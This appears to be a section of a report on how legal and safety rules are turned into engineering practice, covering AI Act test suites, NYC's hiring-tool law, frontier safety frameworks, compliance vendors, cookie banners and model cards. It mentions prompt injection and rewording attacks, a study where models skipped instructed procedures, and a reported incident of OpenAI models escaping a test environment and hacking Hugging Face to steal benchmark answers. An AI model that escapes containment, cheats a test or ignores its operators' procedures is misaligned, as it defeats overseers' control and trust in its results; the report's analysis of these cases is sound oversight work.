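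That average applies to ordinary customers. A dishonest customer can keep rewording a request until it works, or hide instructions in a document the model will read (prompt injection). Several of the security workers Thurner and colleagues interviewed raised such attacks without being asked, and one warned that no reliable defence existed.

Code has weaknesses too. A limit in one payment program doesn't stop an agent from using another program that lacks it. Engineers can also only enforce what they can define exactly. No simple check can tell whether an agent is pressuring a grieving customer, but a capable model can often follow an instruction not to. A team can sensibly use code for exact limits and instructions for judgement, but it loses protection when it puts an exact limit only in the prompt because that is quicker.

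*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. In its best-known result, no model read a set of 50 files one at a time in any of 60 sessions. All six used a tool that processed the files in a batch. But Shin gives the instruction for these sessions as "check these files", which does not forbid the batch tool. When the instruction did forbid it, four models complied 90 to 100 percent of the time, one complied 10 percent of the time, and one never complied. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates do not describe current systems.

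When Shin removed the batch tool, the average rate of reading files individually rose from zero to 75 percent. Another task told models to find personal data, mask it and only then analyse the files. The models followed that order in 4 percent of sessions, even though they had no batch tool. Engineers who need the masking can run a separate program that does it before the model receives any file. The model then can't skip the step, though the program may miss some personal data.

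A team that must rely on instructions should check the record of the model's actions as well as its answer. Shin gave nine people only the models' written output and asked them whether each model had followed the procedure. In all 15 sessions where the model had followed it, the majority failed to recognise that it had.

### Requirements as release tests

Software companies commonly run automatic tests before releasing a new version, and a failed test can block the release. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes 43 such checks for the AI Act's main technical duties (Articles 8 to 15). Some run before release and others while the system is in use. Each produces a record linked to the article it concerns.

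One of their examples is a chatbot that gives credit advice and looks up answers in a collection of documents. The company assesses the chatbot at launch. Three weeks later it updates the documents, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4 to 9 percent. Nobody orders a new assessment because the model has not changed. An automatic check can compare the current documents with those used at the last assessment and trigger a new assessment when they differ. This protects against a common problem, in which a safeguard that worked at launch stops working without anyone noticing.

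Engineers have to turn a law's wording into numbers before they can test a system against it. Article 15 of the Act requires "appropriate" robustness, which Paul and Nandy turn into a minimum score based on the provider's own documented results and a floor set by the state of the art. The Act also requires providers to examine data for possible bias. In a chatbot's answers, bias may lie in tone, caution or level of detail, so Paul and Nandy reduce it to eight measurable features. Their test repeats a request with a demographic detail changed and compares the answers.

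Choosing a number makes an engineer's judgment visible, even if the number is wrong. Paul and Nandy require teams to state and justify every threshold, so a reviewer can ask why the minimum score fell from 95 to 90, which would be impossible if the standard were an engineer's private idea of "appropriate". They tried the checks on two company systems and found everything that a manual expert audit had found, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75 percent less labour. This is a good result, though comparing the checks with an audit cannot reveal problems that both missed.

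Chance can also weaken a test, because AI models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a system must resist at least 90 of 100 attacks, but it actually resists 88 percent on average. It will still pass about one time in three. If the team may rerun a failed test twice, its chance of passing rises to about 70 percent. Banning reruns or using more attacks would restore much of the lost protection.

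Other parts of a requirement are hard to express as a test. One of the 43 checks confirms that the supplier of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, but the check can pass even if the summary is misleading. A test could also confirm that the running app deletes routes after two years, including from the backups that the engineer forgot, but it would not check whether two years is the right limit. Somebody with the authority to change the product still has to ask whether the app needs to collect routes at all.

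## How is a rule narrowed by deciding what it covers?

If an organisation decides that a rule doesn't apply to a product, its team does not have to build or test the safeguard. The rule's wording stays the same, but the people affected by the product lose the protection. They may never find out, because an organisation that considers itself exempt often has nothing to file or publish.

Someone has to decide what each rule covers. Regulators commonly leave the first judgement to the regulated party, which knows its own systems best. But that party also pays for compliance, which gives it a reason to read the rule narrowly.

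### A hiring law that depends on the employer's own account

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further review. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its tool has a low ratio.

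The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its rules. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. As *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, points out, two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Suppose both combine the same three criteria for every applicant:

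| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software score | 40% | 33% |
| Experience | 30% | 33% |
| Interview | 30% | 34% |
| Must audit the software? | Yes | No |

Employer A could put itself in Employer B's position by changing three numbers in a spreadsheet. The software's share of the decision would fall by less than a fifth, but Employer A would no longer have to audit the software.

The definition has a sensible purpose, which is to spare products such as interview-scheduling software a yearly bias audit that would cost money and protect hardly anyone. However, nobody outside the company can see how much weight an employer gives a score. The law gave the department no power to investigate or demand records on its own initiative, so enforcement depended on complaints from applicants who had little way of knowing whether the law covered their case.

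### Why silence proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with a public audit and 13 with a public notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 5 percent had posted an audit.

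The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the results private, sent its notices by email, or put its documents where the students did not find them. Only some of these are violations. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have done so.

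Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not to hire for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether. Employers that avoid the tools do nothing wrong by staying silent, and their applicants face no risk from an unaudited tool.

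Other evidence suggests that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to do this. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers could not prove that withheld audits explain the high ratios. Their sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

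The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the department had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. One company can account for several instances, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. The difference still suggests that the department could have learned more by examining the companies more closely.

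The Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The students had the same trouble. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

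### An exemption that leaves a record

The EU AI Act also lets companies judge their own cases, but it requires them to record the judgement. The Act lists uses of AI that it presumes to be high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available to a system that does one of four things:

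- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- prepares material for an assessment

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether it qualifies. Software that files job applications by department probably would, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work. So Employer B could not avoid the Act by giving the software's score a weight of 33 percent.

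A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request. An authority can overrule the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Regulators have a list of exempt systems to check, which New York City's department lacks. The list will still miss any system whose provider decides it was never in a high-risk category. The words "materially influencing" are also open to interpretation. A tool that only condenses long applications may look preparatory, but it may determine who gets an interview if it omits an applicant's best experience.

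### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

A company that writes its own frontier safety framework also decides when the framework applies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their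 research or escaping their control. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

The dispute concerns one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability, and sets no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column describes the risk as a model that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities.

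Lawyers often interpret a duty in light of its stated purpose, so OpenAI's reading is possible. The critics' reading is more natural, partly because the framework already deals with autonomy elsewhere. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, the document in which the company argues that its protections are good enough. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have used the model widely inside the company, but only after presenting evidence that the model could not act autonomously or showing that other safeguards were sufficient.

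The choice of reading mattered because nobody could measure the ability well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that capability. But for autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

The evidence in the system card was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. Another outside test required the model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Because OpenAI read the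 rule narrowly, it could go ahead without fixing a weakness it had already identified.

### Gemini Deep Think and the earlier evaluation

A company can also narrow a rule by deciding that an old safety evaluation covers an updated product. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher for The Midas Project, describes Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons longer before answering. Google's framework, as quoted by Gallagher, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

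The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations it had carried out confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, since longer reasoning can also raise an existing model's score.

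The quoted commitment depends on how much an update improves performance, so Google's first reply would not settle the matter even if Deep Think did run on the old model. More than doubling a score looks like a material increase. Google could argue that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. The quoted text also calls for evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. If Google tested the update properly, users may have lost no protection, but outsiders had no way to check.

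### When is a narrow reading fair?

An organisation has a better case for a narrow reading if careful readers found the text unclear before anyone had a stake in the answer. OpenAI has some support of this kind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and found the role of long-range autonomy unclear. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said after the release that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

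The organisation should also announce its interpretation before relying on it, while objections can still change the decision. OpenAI published its interpretation in the model's system card, almost ten months after it adopted the framework. This was much better than saying nothing, because it gave outsiders the reasoning they needed to dispute the decision. However, The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. According to Gallagher, Google explained its interpretation in the Deep Think case only when The Midas Project asked.

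A company finds it harder to keep to its interpretation of a rule when following it becomes burdensome. OpenAI's interpretation still required misalignment safeguards for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* described a High-capability model that could search for software vulnerabilities for several days, although people supervised and redirected the work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes The Midas Project's founder, who said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

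OpenAI did take expensive steps after the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also acknowledges that earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. If OpenAI had applied its February reading consistently, it would have had adequate safeguards ready before it made wide internal use of a model with both abilities. OpenAI could reply that the hack happened during a test, which may not count as the "large-scale internal deployment" named in its framework, but that would narrow the same clause a second time.

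## What happens when compliance is bought from a vendor?

Many companies buy software to do part of the work of complying with a rule. The GDPR created a large market for such software. Waldman reports in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition, that the International Association of Privacy Professionals profiled 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in a later edition. In 2017, paying technology vendors was the second most popular way for companies to prepare to comply with the GDPR.

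Similar products now cover security audits and, increasingly, AI. Vanta automates much of the preparation for a security audit. Sacra's research note for investors, *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, puts Vanta's annual revenue at about $220 million when it raised money in 2025. Its competitor Drata had reached $98 million in January 2025. Sacra expects AI governance to become Vanta's next big market.

### What the software covers

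For his research on privacy compliance, Waldman also interviewed vendors and watched demonstrations of their products. He found that many vendors code their own interpretation of the law into their products without help from privacy lawyers. JLINC Labs, for example, had 13 employees, none of them lawyers, but advertised that its technology "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation".

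Almost 72 percent of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving overall GDPR compliance. Most of the products dealt with at most two or three of the law's many requirements. The 72 percent includes any vendor that ever made such a claim, so it is a better measure of the industry's marketing than of its contracts, which may promise much less. Some vendors were more careful. FairWarning, which sells to health care providers, claimed that its program fully addressed five elements of a US health-privacy audit and partly addressed 26 more. A buyer can use a claim like that to work out what remains to be done.

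Waldman argues that vendors focus on the parts of privacy law that are easiest to code. Software is good at finding records, sending reminders and storing answers, but most duties also require a decision that depends on the particular product.

| Duty under the GDPR | What software can do | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Give people their data on request | Find a person's records and track the deadline | Whether the reply is complete and understandable |
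| Keep records of processing | Store an entry for each use of data | Whether the entry matches what the product does |
| Assess risks to people | Provide a template and collect the answers | Whether to change the plan or drop it |
| Collect only necessary data | List the data the product collects | Whether the product needs each item |

A company could buy tools for all four rows without making any of the decisions in the last column. Buyers had little reason to notice this at the demonstrations Waldman attended, because these focused almost entirely on making audit preparation quicker and cheaper. One vendor, AuraPortal, named its product "GDPR Accelerator" and promised compliance "in record time".

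### How a judgement becomes a field in a form

Suppose the company behind the running app buys a tool for privacy assessments. The vendor has to turn the question of whether each piece of data is necessary into database fields, so it provides a menu of purposes, a yes-or-no box for "necessary" and a space for the storage period. The product manager chooses "service improvement", ticks "yes" and enters 24 months, and the tool marks the assessment 100 percent complete.

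The vendor's form has no question about whether the app could calculate distances on the phone without uploading the route. The vendor sells the same form to shops, banks and hospitals, and has never seen the app. The product manager could have raised the issue herself, but because she has completed the form, she thinks she has already answered every question the law requires.

An app company and its vendor can each believe that the other made the legal judgement about what data the app needs. The app company thinks it bought the vendor's legal knowledge, because the vendor advertised the product as GDPR-ready. The vendor thinks the app company's lawyers made the decision, because only the company knows its own business. The decision can therefore go unmade even when both are honest. The app company will usually be legally responsible, because it is the controller.

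The same thing can happen between departments. A former Google employee told Waldman that a manager had said "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In-house lawyers and privacy professionals at three large US technology companies told him that checklists simplify people's jobs and help them follow internal rules. This defence is fair when the items have clear answers, such as "delete old routes from the backups". It works less well for an item such as "confirm that the data are necessary", because a tick shows that somebody reached a conclusion but not how they reached it.

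Large companies can protect themselves better than small ones. They can test a product before buying it, pay for a better one or have the vendor adapt it. A small company usually has to accept the product as sold, including however the vendor's engineers interpreted the law.

### From the cookie banner to the tracker

Most compliance software runs inside the buyer's own systems, where outsiders cannot examine it. Consent management platforms, which websites buy to show cookie banners and record visitors' choices, are an exception because they run in the visitor's browser. EU law requires websites to get consent before storing tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser on different sites. According to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), consent management platforms appeared in early 2018, as the GDPR was about to apply,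 and a handful of companies soon led the market.

A visitor's choice has to pass through several pieces of software before it has any effect:

1. The website loads the platform's code, which displays the banner.
2. The visitor clicks, and the platform stores the choice as a short code called a consent string.
3. Advertising companies' code on the same page asks for the string, or the website sends it to them.
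4. Each advertising company reads the string and should stop tracking a visitor who refused.

*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) describes an older American format with four characters. In the string "1YYN", the 1 gives the version of the format. The first Y means the website told the visitor about the right to opt out, and the second Y means the visitor did so. The N concerns a contract between the website and its advertising partners. If the third character is wrong, the string records a visitor's refusal as permission.

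The advertising industry's standards body, the IAB, wrote this format and its successors but never supplied a complete working system, so each website or platform has to build its own. A platform can also block advertising code until the visitor agrees, so that a refusal works whether or not the advertisers cooperate. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) criticises the more common arrangement, in which the website contacts advertising companies as usual, attaches a note that the visitor has opted out and trusts them to discard the data. The two arrangements differ in much the same way as coding a refund limit into payment software differs from asking an AI agent to respect it.

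### What the first studies found

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined the five most popular consent platforms on leading UK websites. They collected 680 banners and checked them against three minimum conditions drawn from European law: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent met all three. Accepting the median banner meant accepting 315 outside companies at once.

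Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page made refusing take more effort, and consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but a website that earns money from tracking has a reason to hide the button. The platform can let it do so while still displaying a banner that looks compliant.

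*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) identified 1,426 European websites that used the industry's shared consent standard and compared what visitors did with what the consent platform stored. On 141 websites, the platform recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 it recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Detailed tests of 560 websites found at least one suspected violation on 54 percent of them. Visitors can resist pressure from a badly designed banner, but they have no way to refuse when the platform records false consent, and no sign that their refusal has failed.

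### Have the banners improved?

Cookie banners have become more compliant, though slowly. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. By their measure, the compliance rate for offering a "reject all" button rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024. Their software sometimes failed to notice that the button was missing, so the true rate may be lower. They also cite newer work by Nouwens and others, covering the 10,000 most popular websites in each of several countries, in which 15 percent of banners met minimum conditions. That is hardly better than the 2020 figure of 11.8 percent, although the samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

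A cookie notice's refusal button protects people only if clicking it stops the tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that websites sent to known trackers at each stage of a visit.

| Stage of the visit | Average tracker requests |
|---|---|
| Before any choice | 43.4 |
| After accepting | 218.5 |
| After refusing | 44.5 |

Refusing therefore avoids most of the tracking that follows a click on "accept". But websites had already contacted trackers dozens of times before the visitor could choose, and on 62 percent of the 602 sites where the researchers completed a refusal, the number of requests then rose further. Many of these increases were probably small, since the average hardly changed. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) similarly found that after a refusal, browsers sent no additional tracking cookies from those already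 stored, but many websites had begun tracking before the visitor answered.

The results from California are worse. The law there lets a business sell or share most people's data until they opt out, so the string must record an objection rather than permission. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses in late 2025. They opted out in three ways: through the banners of four leading platforms, by inserting consent strings into the page themselves, and with Global Privacy Control, an instruction not to sell a person's data that their browser sends to every site they visit.

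None of these methods did much to reduce the loading of advertising material, including the invisible images that advertisers use for tracking. Websites never sent a consent string to 82.7 percent of the advertisers in the study. This may be partly because fewer than one in five sites used either of the two American formats. A site that still loads advertising is not necessarily breaking the law, because it can show ads without selling personal data. But an advertiser that never receives the string cannot act on it, even if the platform recorded the visitor's choice correctly.

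The records were often wrong too. Aziz and Wilson summarise several earlier studies in which about half of websites failed to record an opt-out sent by the browser signal. In another study, 17 percent of websites failed to record an opt-out that a person had made in the banner. A website owner who has paid for a platform and sees the banner appear may not know that any of this is happening.

### Who answers for the shared standard?

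Many European platforms encode visitors' choices using the Transparency and Consent Framework, written by the trade association IAB Europe. An error in the framework can therefore spread to every website that uses it. A long legal dispute has tested whether IAB Europe shares responsibility for the result.

In February 2022, Belgium's data protection authority ruled that the framework broke the GDPR. The authority found that the consent string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, and fined it €250,000. IAB Europe denied that writing a standard made it a controller and appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

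In March 2024, the Court of Justice held that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that a trade association can be a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps decide how and why it happens, even if it never sees the data. That status does not automatically make the association responsible for what advertisers do with people's data afterwards.

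In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision for procedural errors, but reached much the same conclusions itself and kept the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for how the framework handles people's preferences, though not for the advertising auctions that follow.

This result partly solves the problem of buyer and supplier each leaving the legal judgement to the other, because an organisation that decides how thousands of websites will record consent can now share responsibility if the method is unlawful. It does less about the last step, where an advertiser ignores a refusal or never receives it. The courts also ruled on one trade association with unusual influence over its members, so an ordinary software vendor will not necessarily count as a controller.

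### Certificates without checks

Companies buy certificates to show customers and regulators that somebody has checked their work. The company being checked usually pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be quick and agreeable.

TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that their privacy policies met certain standards. According to Waldman, the US Federal Trade Commission helped establish such seals as a sign of good practice by mentioning a TRUSTe seal in a case against the retailer Toysmart. In 2014, the commission accused TRUSTe of failing to re-examine every website that held its seals each year, as it had promised. Visitors could not tell from a seal whether anyone had examined the website recently.

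In a more recent case, accessiBe sold a tool that used AI to adapt websites for disabled visitors. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced that the company would pay $1 million to settle charges that it had falsely claimed the tool could make any website meet the main international accessibility guidelines. A shop that relied on this claim could have believed it had complied while a blind customer was still unable to use its checkout.

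Computer security has a similar market. Businesses often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects its customers' data. Preparing for one takes a lot of work, and several startups sell software that promises to speed this up. In March 2026, an anonymous critic accused one of them, Delve, of fraud, alleging that it had faked evidence, written auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Sacra, the accusations involve 493 nearly identical reports.

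Delve denied the allegations, saying that "we have never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the certificates, according to the trade news site Infinity Compliance. Even if the accusations prove false, this division of labour is awkward, because the software company organises the evidence while an auditor whom the customer may hardly know signs the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certificates they relied on turn out to be flawed.

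The Journal of Accountancy reports that some accountants warn the push for "fast and easy" reports in large numbers may reduce the reports' quality and objectivity. It also notes that the American Institute of CPAs has issued guidance on the risks of SOC 2 reports. The institute's members check one another's work, and these checks could do more than a customer can, because a reviewer can ask to see the auditor's working papers, while the customer normally receives only the finished report.

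### The case for buying compliance

Vendors can reply that the realistic alternative to their products is often no compliance at all. California and 18 other US states have online privacy laws, and a company with ten employees cannot hire a lawyer to follow each of them. Waldman accepts that vendors can do things that startups cannot do in-house. He objects when a product goes beyond helping with the work and builds in its own interpretation of the law. That line is hard to draw, since even a form with three fields reflects somebody's view of which facts matter.

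Software can also prevent mistakes that people make when they are busy. A tool that searched all the running-app company's storage for personal data might have found the old routes in its backups. Deleting them on time would have protected runners, even if nobody asked whether the company needed the routes.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove disagrees with Waldman more broadly. In his introduction to TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, he writes that many privacy laws and company privacy programmes are generally good, although he thinks the criticism deserves an answer. His view partly fits the evidence on cookie banners, because refusing avoids a great deal of tracking even though the system loses or ignores many refusals.

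The vendors' best argument is that they can change thousands of websites at once, which no regulator could do by visiting each one. Suppose a consent platform serves 10,000 websites with 1,000 visitors a day each, and none of their banners has a refusal button on the first page. If the platform added one to every banner and consent fell by the 22 percentage points that Nouwens and colleagues measured, 2.2 million fewer people would accept tracking each day.

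Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes process a person's data without consent if its "legitimate interest" outweighs the person's own interests. Aziz and Wilson cite two studies in which advertisers misused this exception to ignore refusals on more than 70 percent of the websites examined. After pressure from regulators, version 2.2 of the shared framework closed the loophole for everyone using the framework.

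But vendors have used this power less than one might expect. Dimova and colleagues compared 18 platforms and expected them to converge on a banner that complied with the law, but 55.16 percent of pages using Cookiebot had a refusal button, compared with 13.39 percent of those using Cookies Consent. Most of the improvement since 2018 came from website owners who chose to add the button, and the platforms hardly responded to regulators.

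Platforms may differ partly because website owners who care about privacy choose stricter ones. Vendors' incentives probably matter too, because websites pay for the platforms and many earn money from tracking. A vendor that required websites to make refusal easy could lose business to one that let them decide. Dimova and colleagues recommend that regulators supervise the platforms directly, which would hold every vendor to the same requirements. One of the researchers works for CNIL, the French data protection authority, but the measurements support the recommendation.

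Until regulators do that, a buyer can check the most important result itself. Anyone at the running-app company can open its website, refuse tracking and use the browser's developer tools to see which other companies the page still contacts. If it still contacts advertisers, the company can remove their code or block it until a visitor agrees, even if the platform's records show every refusal logged correctly.

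## Do model cards and system cards disclose what they were meant to?

Anyone who builds on another developer's AI model will find it hard to learn how the model treats different groups of people or what data it was trained on, so they depend heavily on the developer's documentation.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record with nine sections. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019.

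| Section | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | The groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures |
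| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data divide between groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

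Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face-detection model detects 68 percent of faces from a group that makes up a tenth of the test, and 98 percent of the rest. Its average is 95 percent. The researcher Joy Buolamwini found that commercial systems failed to detect her own face, and later helped show that such systems made far more errors with darker-skinned women. The developers had published nothing that would have warned buyers.

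Combinations of groups matter too. In a 1976 case against General Motors, judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. One of the paper's two sample cards is for a program that detects smiles, which wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups. Separate results for men and for older people could also have hidden this problem.

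Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. A developer could withhold details of proprietary training data. They warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and also recommended outside audits.

### What developers filled in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022, only 32,111 of its 74,970 models (43 percent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that indicated which sections the developer had filled in.

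| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, which other developers want to know, and wrote much less about where it fails. Those who reported test results usually gave one score for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original model card proposal.

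In 542 of the 639 cards with an environmental section, the software used to build the model generated that section's text automatically. Automatically filling in a section works for carbon emissions, which a program can estimate, but it would work less well for limitations, because a program cannot easily identify unwise uses of a model.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards. The team then compared the change in downloads with that of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent, while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2 percent for both the models with new cards and the comparison group.

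The researchers suggest Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the smaller batch only a week later, so its follow-up period also included the holiday. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that cards attract users, and it did not measure whether those users chose more suitable models or avoided harmful uses. The 40-minute figure may be more useful, because it suggests that lack of time does not fully explain the missing cards. A proper test of each group would take much longer.

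These figures are now four years old, and popular models have better documentation today. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card and 75.2 percent had fields about safety, but only 36.6 percent mentioned harmful bias. A mention may not tell a user much, since many developers wrote only that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested it or what had gone wrong.

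Smaller samples had similar results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while roughly 60 covered uses to avoid. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

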